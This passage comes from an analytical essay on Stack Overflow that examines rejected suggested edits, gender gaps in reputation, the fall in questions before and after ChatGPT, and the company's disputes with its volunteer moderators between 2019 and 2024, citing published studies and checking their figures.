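Asking isn't the only way for a newcomer to meet the site's gatekeepers, since reviewers also judge suggested edits. Shanto and colleagues examined nearly 3.9 million of these suggestions, made up to May 2023. Reviewers accepted 84% of them and rejected 609,495. (The researchers left out another 147,453 rejections that happened only because someone else had edited the post at the same time.)

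The 84% acceptance rate for suggested edits doesn't suggest that insiders were shutting others out. It is far higher than the 2% reopening rate for closed questions on Programmers, but the two rates aren't equivalent. Approving an edit usually means accepting a small improvement, while reopening a question means overturning a decision that several people have made.

To find out why reviewers rejected edits, two of the researchers read a random sample of 690 and assigned each to one of 17 reasons.

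- About 53% offered little real improvement. Minor formatting changes alone made up 36% of the sample.
- About 26% would have made the post wrong or otherwise damaged it.
- About 20% misused the edit form, for example to ask a question or post a comment.

If the sample is typical, about 4% of all suggested edits were harmful ones that reviewers stopped. That is a modest benefit of checking edits before they appear, but it doesn't show that reviewers need thousands of points, since members with much less reputation might have caught the same mistakes.

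It is harder to judge whether reviewers should reject trivial edits. Among rejected edits, trivial ones outnumbered harmful ones two to one, and rejecting a correct but tiny change does little to protect readers. But trivial edits take up reviewers' time, and if reviewers accepted them all, a member could collect hundreds of points by making small punctuation changes.

Accepted and rejected edits differed more in the writer's past record than in anything else, including the edit itself. People whose earlier suggestions had mostly been accepted were more likely to have new ones accepted, most likely because some people are better at editing or have learned what reviewers want.

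That gives some support to judging people by their record, but only their record on the same task, and members can earn the editing privilege entirely by answering questions. Shanto and colleagues also warn that repeated rejections without a useful explanation may discourage people who are still learning the site's norms. The standard reasons reviewers can select are broad, so a newcomer may learn that two reviewers rejected her edit but not how to improve it.

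## 2012–2021: Gender and nationality among high-reputation users

When Hanlon admitted in 2018 that many people found Stack Overflow hostile, he mentioned women and people of color in particular. Women are scarce among the members with the most points, so they are probably also scarce among those who can close other members' questions.

There may be few women among high-reputation users because few join the site. Those who do join may spend their time on activities that earn few points, or leave before they have earned many. Voters may also give women fewer points for equally good posts. These causes call for different remedies, since fairer voting would do little for a site that few women join.

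### Guessing gender from a username

Stack Overflow profiles don't state members' gender, so researchers have to guess it. Most use genderComputer, a program that looks up a member's name in lists of first names and takes account of their country if they give one. The country helps because someone called Andrea is probably a woman in Britain but a man in Italy.

May, Wachs and Hannak (2018), in *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow*, used a program to label the gender of 565,171 members with at least 100 points. It labelled 238,150 as men and 24,717 as women, and could not classify 302,304. The researchers checked 100 labels of each gender by hand and agreed with 97 of those for men but only 44 of those for women.

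Errors like these make differences between men and women look smaller than they are. Suppose men average 1,700 points and women 900. If 56 of every 100 people labelled as women are really men, that group will average 1,348 points, and more than half of the gap will disappear.

May and colleagues therefore kept only the people whom a second, stricter program labelled the same way. They compared the remaining 10,571 women with an equal number of randomly chosen men. Hand checks now matched 84% of the labels for women and 96% of those for men.

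The final sample still leaves out anyone with an ambiguous username, and such people may experience the site differently. For *Gender Disparities in Stack Overflow’s Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), Amendola, Rulli and colleagues paid people to guess the gender behind usernames. Of 17 names that genderComputer couldn't classify, people guessed that 14 belonged to men. A woman with such a name might therefore avoid any bias against women.

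### Reading without posting

*Paradise Unplugged* (Ford, Smith and colleagues, 2016) cites a company survey in which women made up only 5.8% of active contributors, although they were about 20% of the site's visitors. The company said its internal figures suggested a smaller imbalance. Women were 7.6% of respondents in the 2017 survey, according to May and colleagues. *Trouble in programmer's paradise* (Brooke, 2021) reports that 91.5% of respondents in 2020 were men.

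These surveys include only people who choose to respond, and they can no longer show whether the share of women is changing. Amendola and colleagues say the company stopped asking about gender in 2023 because of privacy concerns. The 2026 results were still to come that October, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

Ford and colleagues interviewed 22 women, including one of the site's 100 highest scorers, to find out why women who used the site didn't contribute. They identified 14 barriers. Eleven of the women didn't know about features such as badges and bounties, and one said she would have created an account if she had known it brought any perks. Nine worried that their question might be a duplicate or unimportant.

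Ten women said that only hard questions were left to answer. Any latecomer could face this problem, but it may affect women more if they tend to join later.

The researchers then asked 134 women and 1,336 men how much each barrier stopped them from contributing. Women rated five barriers significantly higher, including doubting that they had enough expertise, feeling overwhelmed by competing with so many users, and not knowing the site's features. The other barriers either affected men and women alike or mattered more to other groups, such as industry programmers.

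Women's participation also varies between technical communities, as Vasilescu, Capiluppi and Serebrenik found in *Gender, representation and online participation* (2014). They studied Stack Overflow and support communities for Drupal and WordPress, two programs for building websites. According to Ford and colleagues, Vasilescu's work on Stack Overflow also found that women left sooner than men, although they posted more questions and received as many answers. A shortage of answers therefore doesn't seem to explain why they left.

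Ford, Harkins and Parnin reported in *Someone Like Me* (2017) that women who encountered other women on the site took part sooner. If seeing other women was the cause, a shortage of women could perpetuate itself. But the finding could also arise because some subjects attract more women and are easier to join in.

Amendola and colleagues found that women had a modest preference for answering other women's questions. In the two samples, they did so 1.19 and 1.32 times as often as they would have if they had ignored the asker's gender. Men showed almost no preference.

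### Leaving early and answering less

Brooke classified 560,106 accounts in the United States, Canada and Britain by how masculine or feminine their usernames were. Clearly feminine names made up 14% of all the accounts, 11% of those with more than 15 points, and about 10% of those with more than 100.

Of the feminine accounts, 27% had more than 15 points, compared with 38% of the masculine ones. Two upvotes on answers are enough to pass 15 points, so many of the women missing from the high-reputation group had either hardly posted or received almost no votes. Most of them stayed far below the 3,000 points needed to close questions.

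May and colleagues found that, among members with at least 100 points, men averaged 1,703 points and women 942, or 55% as many. The median woman had 73% as many points as the median man. The gap in the averages is wider because men are especially common among the highest scorers.

Men had written an average of 39.8 answers and women 19.5, but women had asked slightly more questions (16.4 versus 13.5). Men's accounts were about seven months older.

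May and colleagues estimated how much these differences mattered with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method economists use to study pay gaps. Suppose men write 40 answers and earn 22 points for each, while women write 20 and earn 20 points for each. Men then have 880 points and women 400. At a common rate of 21 points per answer, men's 20 extra answers account for 420 points of the 480-point gap. The other 60 come from the difference in points per answer.

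In the real data, measured differences between men and women explained 89% of the gap in the logarithm of reputation, a scale that keeps a few huge scores from dominating the result. The number of answers accounted for 75% of the gap and account age for 22%. These add up to more than 89% because other differences, such as women asking more questions, narrowed the gap.

Account age matters because older answers have had longer to collect votes. Part of the gap between men and women therefore comes from the advantage of joining early, since most early users were men.

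An explained gap can still be unfair. If a woman stops after three answers because of rude comments or low scores, the method counts the answers she never wrote as a difference in activity, just as it would if she had lost interest.

### Whether women earn less for the same answer

The unexplained 11% could include bias among voters. In May and colleagues' model, doubling the number of answers was associated with about 37% more reputation for women and 50% more for men. But they had no independent measure of answer quality. They concluded that discrimination was at most a limited cause of the gap.

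Brooke disagrees that activity explains the gap in average reputation, because the median user had written two answers whatever their apparent gender. But in the same data, users with masculine usernames averaged 8.8 answers and those with feminine usernames averaged 6.8. These averages are more relevant to the gap, which depends heavily on a small number of very active people.

Brooke's stronger evidence is that answers from feminine usernames had a lower average score than those from masculine ones (1.91 compared with 2.06), despite containing more signs of effort, such as code, links and helpful formatting. She based these signs partly on Skeet's advice about writing good answers. She concluded that voters were undervaluing women's work.

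A well-formatted answer can still be wrong, however. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how long each answer had been on the site or how many people had viewed the question. If women's answers were newer, they would have had fewer votes even if voters were fair.

Even if bias caused the whole difference in scores, its direct effect on reputation would be small. A difference of 0.15 votes is worth about 1.5 points per answer. Women in May and colleagues' sample averaged 19.5 answers, so the difference would total about 30 points, while the gap in average reputation between men and women was 761. The indirect effect could be larger if women stop answering because of low scores.

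Amendola and colleagues tested for bias differently, using questions that both a man and a woman had answered. They removed the writers' names and had five AI language models each pick the best answer. If askers favoured men, they would choose a man's answer over a woman's better one more often than the reverse. The rates of the two outcomes differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and neither was consistently higher.

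The models' judgments matched those of paid human reviewers on only 54% to 76% of a set of test questions, and the reviewers often disagreed with one another. A small bias could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

The test also covered only which answer the asker accepted, but members earn most of their points from other people's votes. Women's answers in the wider data had lower average scores, 1.69 against 2.04. This gap doesn't establish bias, since the same doubts about age and popularity apply, but voting could be unfair even if askers choose fairly.

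Men posted the first answer to over 91% of questions, and Amendola and colleagues suggest that women may therefore also lose out by answering later. However, the paper's figures for the number of men and women and their average activity imply that men wrote about 92% of all answers, so men would have posted about that share of first answers even if they were no faster than women.

The evidence for unequal rewards is much weaker than the evidence that few women join and that those who stay write fewer answers. May and colleagues sampled equal numbers of men and women, so their sample can't show the effect of who joins. If women are 10% of members and do as well as men, they will still be only about 10% of curators.

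### Raising the points for questions

The 2010 cut in points for questions disadvantaged users who mainly asked questions. May and colleagues recalculated everyone's score as if upvotes on questions and answers both earned 10 points. With that change, women's average score rose from 55% to 71% of men's, and the median woman had 16% more points than the median man.

On these averages, the gap shrinks from 45% to 29%, a reduction closer to a third than to the half they describe. They also assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, although they admit that men might respond to the new rewards by asking more questions.

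The recalculation changed much less among the highest scorers. The top tenth of members wrote 68% of the answers but asked only 28% of the questions, so most of the extra points went to lower-scoring members. Typical members in the sample had only a few hundred points. The new rule would therefore help more women earn minor privileges than earn the power to close questions.

In November 2019 Stack Overflow made this change and applied it to all past votes, expecting about 2.4 million people to gain points. It argued that writing a good question takes skill, because the asker has to explain a problem to strangers who can't see their screen, and it wanted to show that it valued this work. The announcement didn't mention gender.

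It also did not explain why some of the company's reasons for the 2010 cut no longer applied. May and colleagues had already answered one of those reasons, suggesting that better moderation and duplicate detection had probably made it less common to collect points by asking repetitive questions.

People who had lost the power to close questions in 2010 could regain it through the recalculation. The company asked people with new privileges to coach other askers gently. Giving askers more power might make curators more sympathetic to newcomers. But because the change covered old votes, it also rewarded early askers, whose questions had been collecting votes the longest.

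The change's effect on participation is hard to determine because the company introduced its new question form to everyone at about the same time. In an earlier trial, the form had led more people to start and post questions without lowering the questions' quality. Any rise in questions after November 2019 could therefore have come from the form rather than the points. The trial result also makes it less likely that the form had reduced rude comments by discouraging people from asking questions.

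Comparing average reputation before and after the change doesn't settle its effect on women either.

| Study and members included | Men's average | Women's average | Women's as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues: at least 100 points | 1,703 | 942 | 55% |
| Brooke: more than 100 points, in three countries | 2,604 | 1,987 | 76% |
| Brooke: more than 15 points, in three countries | 1,531 | 1,018 | 66% |
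| Amendola and colleagues: answered since 2017 | 1,529 | 973 | 64% |

Brooke used the latest quarterly data available in November 2019, so her figures probably predate the change in the points rules. Yet women with more than 100 points already had 76% as many points as men, more than the 71% that May and colleagues predicted under the new rules. Which members and countries a study includes seems to affect the result at least as much as the points rule might.

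### Nationality and language

These studies provide much less evidence about nationality than about gender. Brooke deliberately limited her study to three mainly English-speaking countries. Amendola and colleagues left out people who hadn't given a name and location, which cut their sample from about 3 million answerers to roughly 1 million. May and colleagues warn that programs for guessing gender make more mistakes with non-Western names, so their findings may not apply to women in much of the world.

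Brooke cites Stephany, Braesemann and Graham (2020) as showing that a user's location can significantly affect how others judge their contributions. That would fit prejudice among voters, but language could produce a similar pattern. Stack Overflow's main site operates in English. If two programmers know the same solution, but one can write it in ten minutes and the other, working in a second language, needs twenty, the fluent writer will usually post first and collect the early votes.

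Voters could then treat both answers fairly and still leave the second programmer with fewer points. To separate prejudice from the effects of language, researchers would have to compare answers from different countries that were equally correct, equally clear and posted equally soon after the question.

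## 2014–2026: The fall in contributions, and how much of it came before ChatGPT

However fairly members vote, they can only reward answers while people keep asking questions. In March 2014, Stack Overflow's busiest month, people asked about 207,000 questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that they asked 969 in September 2026.

Monthly questions had already fallen by almost half when OpenAI released ChatGPT, an AI chatbot that can write and explain code, on 30 November 2022, so something else must have started the fall. But in less than four years after the release, monthly questions fell by about 99% from their level at that time.

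### Questions by year

The most detailed totals come from the marketing news site PPC Land, which took them from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. The totals exclude deleted questions.

| Year | Questions | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | – |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −20% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −15% |
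| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −39% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −64% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −82% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −95% |

The busiest month was in 2014, but the busiest year was 2016, and the yearly total stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017. People who date the decline to 2014 are therefore describing the end of growth. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, in which a former member counts each month's questions, dates the sustained fall to March 2018, when people asked 14.2% fewer questions than a year earlier.

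The number of questions rose again in 2020. In April, early in the pandemic, people asked 182,854 questions, not far below the record. The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that programmers who were suddenly working from home were asking Stack Overflow what they would otherwise have asked a colleague. From June, the number of questions fell faster than it had before the pandemic.

In 2019 the yearly total was already 20% below its peak, so AI assistants can't have started the decline. CNews dates the start to 2021 and links it to the first AI programming assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview that June. Copilot may have contributed to the fall in 2021 and 2022.

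By Cornelißen's count, people asked 109,120 questions in November 2022, 17,915 in December 2024 and 1,019 in August 2026. The August figure may be unusually low, because CNews reports that the company stopped people from posting for part of that period. People asked 808 questions in the first 24 days of October, a pace of about 1,040 for the month. The monthly count may have levelled off at around 1,000, though three months are too few to tell.

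How much of the fall came before ChatGPT depends on how you measure it. The monthly number of questions fell by about 206,000 between March 2014 and September 2026, and 98,000 of that drop, or 48%, came by November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

The monthly number of questions roughly halved once in the nearly nine years before ChatGPT and has halved almost seven times since. From 2020 to 2022, questions fell by about 15% a year. If they had kept falling at that rate, people would have asked about 817,000 in 2025, more than seven times as many as they did. The earlier causes had made the site much less busy, but on that trend it would still be getting tens of thousands of questions a month.

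### The 250,000 peak and deleted questions

ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* gives a different peak, of more than 250,000 questions a month in the mid-2010s. ITPro doesn't explain the figure, but it probably includes deleted questions. The Data Explorer can also count deleted questions, using queries like those in jpluimers's *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (2026).

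If both peaks are right and refer to the same month, at least 17% of that month's questions are no longer on the site. ITPro compares its peak with 2,640 questions in January 2026. PPC Land found 2,910 for January even without counting deleted questions, so ITPro's two figures probably aren't comparable.

PPC Land argues that leaving out deleted questions makes the fall look smaller than it was, because members have had more years to delete the older ones. That effect seems tiny. Between August and late October 2026, the count of questions from March 2014 dropped from 207,204 to 207,169. At that rate, deletion would remove less than 1% of the month's questions in ten years.

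The share of questions that members delete soon after posting matters more. If they deleted 17% in 2014 and delete 35% now, the count exaggerates the fall, but if the share is smaller now than in 2014, the count understates the fall.

Some recent counts have also risen, which deletion can't explain. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions and Futurism's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* gives 3,607. PPC Land found 3,314 the following August, but by late October the count was 4,166. Between August and October, the count for June 2026 rose from 1,076 to 1,705, while July's fell from 1,442 to 1,175.

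Deleting questions can only lower a count, so a higher count may mean that members restored some questions or that the database began treating other kinds of post as questions. A difference of a few hundred questions is too small to cast doubt on a fall of more than 200,000, but it makes small rises and falls in 2026 hard to interpret.

Deletion matters more for the slow decline before ChatGPT. Suppose people keep asking 200,000 questions a month, but the share that curators delete rises from 15% to 25%. The number still on the site then falls by 12%, from 170,000 to 150,000 a month.

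### Answers fell faster than questions

A site can lose askers and answerers at different rates, so answers need separate figures. The blog post by jpluimers has a graph of questions and answers, including deleted posts. It shows more than one answer per question until about 2018 and less than one from 2020.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) allows a rough check. It counts questions and answers together, and found about 110,000 posts a week at the start of 2016 and about 60,000 just before ChatGPT's release. Subtracting PPC Land's question counts leaves the number of answers.

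| Per week | 2016 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 110,000 | 60,000 | −45% |
| Questions | 42,000 | 26,000 | −39% |
| Answers | 68,000 | 34,000 | −50% |
| Answers per question | 1.6 | 1.3 | |

The ratios are higher than those in the blog post, probably because these counts exclude deleted questions, many of which never had an answer. But both sources show answers falling faster than questions before ChatGPT existed.

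Neither source gives the number of people who were answering. Half as many answers could mean that half as many people were answering, or that the same people each wrote half as many. It could also mean that later questions had only one sensible answer, so fewer people had anything to add.

### Did stricter closing drive people away?

The popular argument is that curators began closing questions faster in 2014, askers felt unwelcome, and the number of questions fell. The Pragmatic Engineer's writer remembers feeling that "site moderators had gone on a power trip" by closing legitimate questions, and says he stopped asking around then.

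The timing suggests that the change in 2014 didn't cause the fall, because growth was already slowing before it and the yearly total didn't peak until two years after it. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives 132,946 questions for March 2012, 173,606 for March 2013 and 207,189 for March 2014, so annual growth dropped from 31% to 19%.

The timing therefore fits the argument badly, though it doesn't refute it. The number of programmers was probably growing, and new askers could have replaced the ones whom curators discouraged. The harm could also have built up slowly. Suppose newcomers ask 100,000 questions a month and curators start closing an extra 10% of them. If each extra closure discourages someone from asking two more questions over the following years, the site's monthly total would gradually fall by 20,000 questions, or about a tenth.

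Closing questions more efficiently could also lower the count without discouraging anyone, because curators delete many of the questions they close. To find out whether people were asking fewer questions, you would have to track individual askers.

Many newcomers seem to have had a discouraging start. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which ran into an obstacle such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score. That figure combines questions closed by curators with questions nobody answered, which are different problems, and it doesn't show whether these users came back.

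When closing a question took five votes, researchers could have compared newcomers whose questions got five votes with newcomers whose questions stopped at four. The questions would have been of fairly similar quality, so if the first group later asked much less, closing would be the likely reason. During the company's month-long trial of three votes in 2019, curators closed more of the questions they had nominated, so researchers could also compare people who asked during the trial with people who asked just before it. Either comparison would be more useful than another graph of monthly totals, and neither would need an unusual amount of data.

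### Had people already asked everything?

If people were asking less because the site already answered more of their questions, growth should have slowed gradually, easy questions should have run out before hard ones, and people should have kept reading the site. New programming languages would still bring new questions, but jpluimers thinks few have become popular in the past decade.

The gradual slowing before 2014 and the long plateau fit this explanation well, but the pandemic fits it less well. If people had stopped asking mainly because the answers were already there, those who lost access to their colleagues should have turned to the existing answers. Instead, people asked nearly as many new questions in April 2020 as in the record month six years earlier, even though more than ten million questions had been asked since then.

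A complete collection of questions and answers can't explain any of the collapse after 2022. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, the number of questions people asked in a year fell by 92%, but the total on the site grew by only about 6%, so the collection can't have become complete that quickly.

### Other places to ask

The pandemic suggests that people ask on Stack Overflow when they have nowhere easier to go. If so, new places to ask should have drawn questions away, just as Stack Exchange drew R users away from their mailing list after 2010.

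Besides the video tutorials and chat groups that The Pragmatic Engineer lists, programmers could use GitHub Issues, the discussion pages attached to software projects on the code-sharing site. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer interviewed by ITPro, now usually ends up on these pages, where he can read what the software's developers say about a problem. For a question about one particular program, that is often better than asking strangers.

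This explanation fits the timing of the faster fall after June 2020, when many programmers had got used to working through chat services, but there is no count of the questions that moved. Researchers could measure public discussions on GitHub and check whether Stack Overflow lost the most questions about projects with active discussion pages. They can't easily count the questions in private chat groups, where most of the lost questions may have gone.

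The effect of changes in search traffic should be easier to see. Most readers arrive from a search engine, so if fewer reached the site, fewer would ask questions. But the figures for visits are disputed. In 2023 a chart seemed to show that the site had lost half its traffic. Gergely's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* puts the loss nearer 35% after allowing for a change in how the site measured visits, and Stack Overflow itself put it at about 5%.

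If the company was right, people were still reading the site in 2023 while asking 41% fewer questions than the year before, so a loss of readers can't have been the main cause. Search has probably mattered more since then. Schmalbach used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day, and says he now usually just reads the AI-written summary at the top of Google's results. PPC Land describes an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which those summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%. But Google's summaries came too late to explain the fall in contributions before ChatGPT.

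### Too many questions for the experts

Growth can harm a question-and-answer site, because it is much easier to attract someone with a problem than someone who can solve it. Suppose members ask 1,000 questions a week, and 100 experts answer ten each. If the number of questions triples while the number of experts grows by half, members ask 3,000 questions a week and the experts can answer only 1,500. Some askers get no answer and leave. The experts have to search through more questions to find an interesting one, so some of them leave too.

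Answers per question should therefore fall as the site grows, which is consistent with the fall before 2018. Between 2018 and 2022, people asked fewer questions every year except 2020. If the number of questions were the only problem, the experts should have caught up then, but the number of answers fell even faster than the number of questions.

Something was therefore reducing the supply of answers as well. Experts may have burned out during the busy years and not come back, in which case the damage from growth would have continued after the growth ended. They may have had less to gain from answering once they had earned every privilege. Or they may have moved to places like GitHub along with the people they used to help. The totals are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

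No single proposed cause explains all of the fall before ChatGPT. The growing stock of existing answers best explains the slowdown, other places to ask best explain the rise and fall around 2020, and a shortage of willing experts best explains why answers fell faster than questions. Closing questions may have contributed to all three causes, for instance by making chat groups more attractive. But no study has shown how many people it drove away, and the monthly totals don't measure this.

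### Isolating ChatGPT's effect

The number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT's release, so comparing the months before and after it would overstate ChatGPT's effect. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors therefore compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less.

Two were programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. Their users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT because OpenAI didn't offer it in Russia or China, though people could get around the restriction. The other two were Mathematics and MathOverflow, for university-level and research-level mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

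The method is called difference-in-differences. If posts fell by 25% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other sites over the same weeks, Stack Overflow would have 83% (0.75/0.90) as many posts as if it had followed the others, so the estimated effect would be a fall of 17%.

The researchers used weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted the equation

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated + error

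The site effect accounts for differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for anything that affects all of them at once, such as Christmas. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites. In an earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), β was −0.17, a fall of 15.6% (1 − e^−0.17).

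In the published version, activity over six months was on average about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap grew as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of that period.

Over those months, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. If ChatGPT reduced posts by 25%, Stack Overflow would have had about 53,000 without it, so ChatGPT caused roughly two-thirds of the drop. The paper describes the whole drop as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline. But at the rate it gives for that decline, about 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year, the drop equals just under three years' worth.

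The 25% figure covers both questions and answers. In the earlier version, the estimate for questions alone was smaller, about 11%, and less statistically certain, so answers probably fell more than questions again. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that members wrote 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, and that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. The study had no comparison sites, so these figures include the decline that was already under way.

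Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors consider 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. But it could also be too high. Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers, and any that moderators deleted before the researchers collected their data would make the fall look larger. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted the lives of many users of the Russian site early in the period, though that can't explain the results from the other three sites.

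The privilege system can't be the whole reason for Stack Overflow's decline after ChatGPT, because three of the four comparison sites, the Russian site and both mathematics sites, belong to the same network and also tie powers to reputation. All four had followed a similar path to Stack Overflow until ChatGPT arrived, when Stack Overflow's contributions fell relative to theirs. The system could still have made people readier to leave once they had an alternative, which most users of the other sites didn't yet have.

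### Who stopped posting

The researchers sorted posts by how many their author had written before: none, 1 to 10, 11 to 100, or more than 100. Posts fell by similar amounts in every group, so ChatGPT did not appear to have taken mainly beginners' questions. The votes that posts received hardly changed, so there was no sign that the worst posts had disappeared and the best had stayed. Activity fell most in the most widely used languages, such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most examples to learn from.

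*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found a clearer shift. It used an AI system to classify 54,600 questions from a five-year period as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before the release of generative AI to about 6.7% three years after it. The code in questions also became more complex.

If those shares are applied to Cornelißen's totals, people asked about 36,500 basic questions in November 2022 and 280 in December 2025, a fall of 99%. Harder questions also fell by 95%, from about 72,600 to 3,900. The average question became more advanced mostly because basic questions fell even faster than harder ones.

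### Why the fall kept accelerating

ChatGPT's early effect was far too small to account for a fall of 99%, and no study has repeated the comparison for the later years. Repeating it now would be difficult because AI systems have become good at mathematics and few sites remain unaffected. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the rules on AI content also disrupted the site, so nobody can attribute the whole fall after 2022 to AI.

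Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 86% between 2023 and 2025. They would have fallen by about 63% if every developer who used AI tools had stopped asking questions and everyone else had carried on as before. This estimate is based on Stack Overflow's surveys, in which 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so the share not using them fell from 56% to 21% over the period.

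The people who answer these surveys may not be typical, but such a large gap suggests that developers who weren't using AI also stopped asking. As a site loses members, the rest have less reason to stay, because a question that once got an answer in minutes may now wait for days. Bennett, a Stack Overflow member, found that questions were down 75.6% year on year in September 2025, and that this decline grew every month until it reached 85.9%. We would expect such an acceleration if each departure encouraged others.

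Not every site where people ask for help saw a large fall in questions after ChatGPT. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with other Reddit communities, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4% over the first six months. That limit is well below the 25% fall for Stack Overflow, and also below the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for advice communities on Reddit.

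People may have left Stack Overflow but stayed on Reddit because ChatGPT was particularly good at programming, and because people on Reddit may want company as much as information. The difference between the sites therefore doesn't by itself show that unfriendliness drove people away from Stack Overflow. Comparing programming questions on both sites would be a fairer test. If people kept asking them on Reddit but stopped on Stack Overflow, the culture or the rules would be a much more likely reason.

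### The company's objection to counting questions

In October 2026, Stack Overflow replied to reports of its death. In a post that Slashdot reproduces, its senior vice-president of community argues that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge and of the company. People now get Stack Overflow's answers through AI tools that learned from them, and the company sells other products to businesses. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had told ITPro much the same, saying that few of those sharing the chart of falling questions "know the reality of our business".

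This is fair as a point about the business. The number of new questions doesn't measure the company's income or the usefulness of the roughly 24 million questions already on the site. Someone who uses an answer from 2012 to fix a bug adds nothing to the count.

The post also says that 64% of respondents to the 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, which agrees with the research. It adds that developers report asking more advanced questions. That may be true of the people who still ask, but so few remain that the site gets far fewer advanced questions than it did in 2022.

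Fewer questions make privileges harder to earn, because members get most of their points by answering other people's questions. An ordinary member might once have averaged 27.5 points per answer. At that rate, one answer to each of September's 969 questions would earn about 27,000 points in total. If newcomers wrote all of those answers, at most eight of them could reach the 3,000 points needed to vote to close a question. In practice, they would be competing with members who passed that threshold years ago.

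## 2019–2024: Disputes between the company and its volunteer moderators

Curators and elected moderators have a lot of power over other people's posts but much less over the company, which writes the software and the rules and can dismiss any moderator. Between 2019 and 2024, volunteers publicly opposed several of the company's decisions. If experienced insiders controlled the site, they should have been able to stop the decisions they disliked.

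### Relicensing old posts

Members publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. On 5 September 2019 the company announced a change to the licence that also applied to posts members had already written.

In *Firing mods forced relicensing*, a member complains that the company hadn't discussed the new licence with anyone beforehand and that many people thought the change was illegal. Someone who posted an answer in 2010 had agreed to the terms in force then, and it wasn't obvious that the company could replace them later. The company took three weeks to reply and, according to this member, still didn't address the objections. This account gives only the critics' side, though the member also thought the new licence might be an improvement.

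The company prevailed, and the site was still using a newer version of the licence in 2024. The change affected everyone who had ever posted, but even users with the highest reputation had no vote on it.

### The removal of Monica Cellio

Three weeks after the licence announcement, the company dismissed Monica Cellio, a well-known elected moderator on several of the network's sites. The moderators of the site for Blender, a 3D graphics program, described the events in *The moderators of Blender Stack Exchange are on strike*. On 18 September, they learned in a moderators-only chat room that the code of conduct would soon include a rule about pronouns. Cellio considered singular "they" ungrammatical and wouldn't use it. She then corresponded with the company by email, and on 27 September it removed her moderator powers without warning.

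Cellio said an employee had dismissed her because they assumed she would break a rule that didn't exist yet, according to Slashdot's *Stack Exchange Removes Moderator For Preferred Pronouns Policy*. About 20 of some 600 moderators distanced themselves from the network over the following weeks, and Blender's moderators stopped work.

The moderators who resigned did so for different reasons, not only to support Cellio. A moderator of the literature site wrote that she resigned because other moderators and staff had made her feel unwelcome for her queerness.

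In early October Stack Exchange apologised for the pain it had caused and admitted that it had lost many people's trust. It promised to involve moderators in decisions instead of telling them afterwards, to change how it removed moderators, and to produce a second draft of the new code of conduct.

The company stood by the rule itself. Stack Exchange's published guidance asked members to use a person's stated pronouns when they knew them. In *Iterating on inclusion* (2019), Stack Overflow warned that it would remove anyone, including a moderator, who wilfully broke the code after the company had raised the issue with them.

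Cellio raised $25,314 for legal action, and she and the company settled in December. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Exchange Apologizes, Offers 'Possible Reinstatement' To Moderator Removed Over Pronouns Policy*, the company accepted that she hadn't acted with "malicious intent". But it also described her as confused about what the code required, and stopped well short of admitting that it had been wrong about her. Almost four years later, some members signed the 2023 strike letter under usernames that included "Reinstate Monica".

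An elected position that was supposed to last for life ended suddenly. The volunteers' protests helped win an apology and a promise of fairer procedures, but they did not stop the rule.

Osborne argues in *Silencing Tactics* that the volunteers shut people out by responding to the policy with rhetorical tactics that prevented a proper discussion of why pronouns matter. Osborne uses the philosopher Kristie Dotson's idea of "testimonial smothering", in which people hold back what they could say because they expect their listeners not to take it in. If Osborne is right, experienced members were silencing other users while accusing the company of ignoring them. Both complaints could be true, since people can have little say over a company's decisions and still dominate the discussion of them.

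### The moderator agreement

Moderators had objected to having to enforce new rules they had no chance to comment on. Former community manager Jon Ericson recalls in *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023) that the two sides then agreed on policy changes meant to prevent mass resignations.

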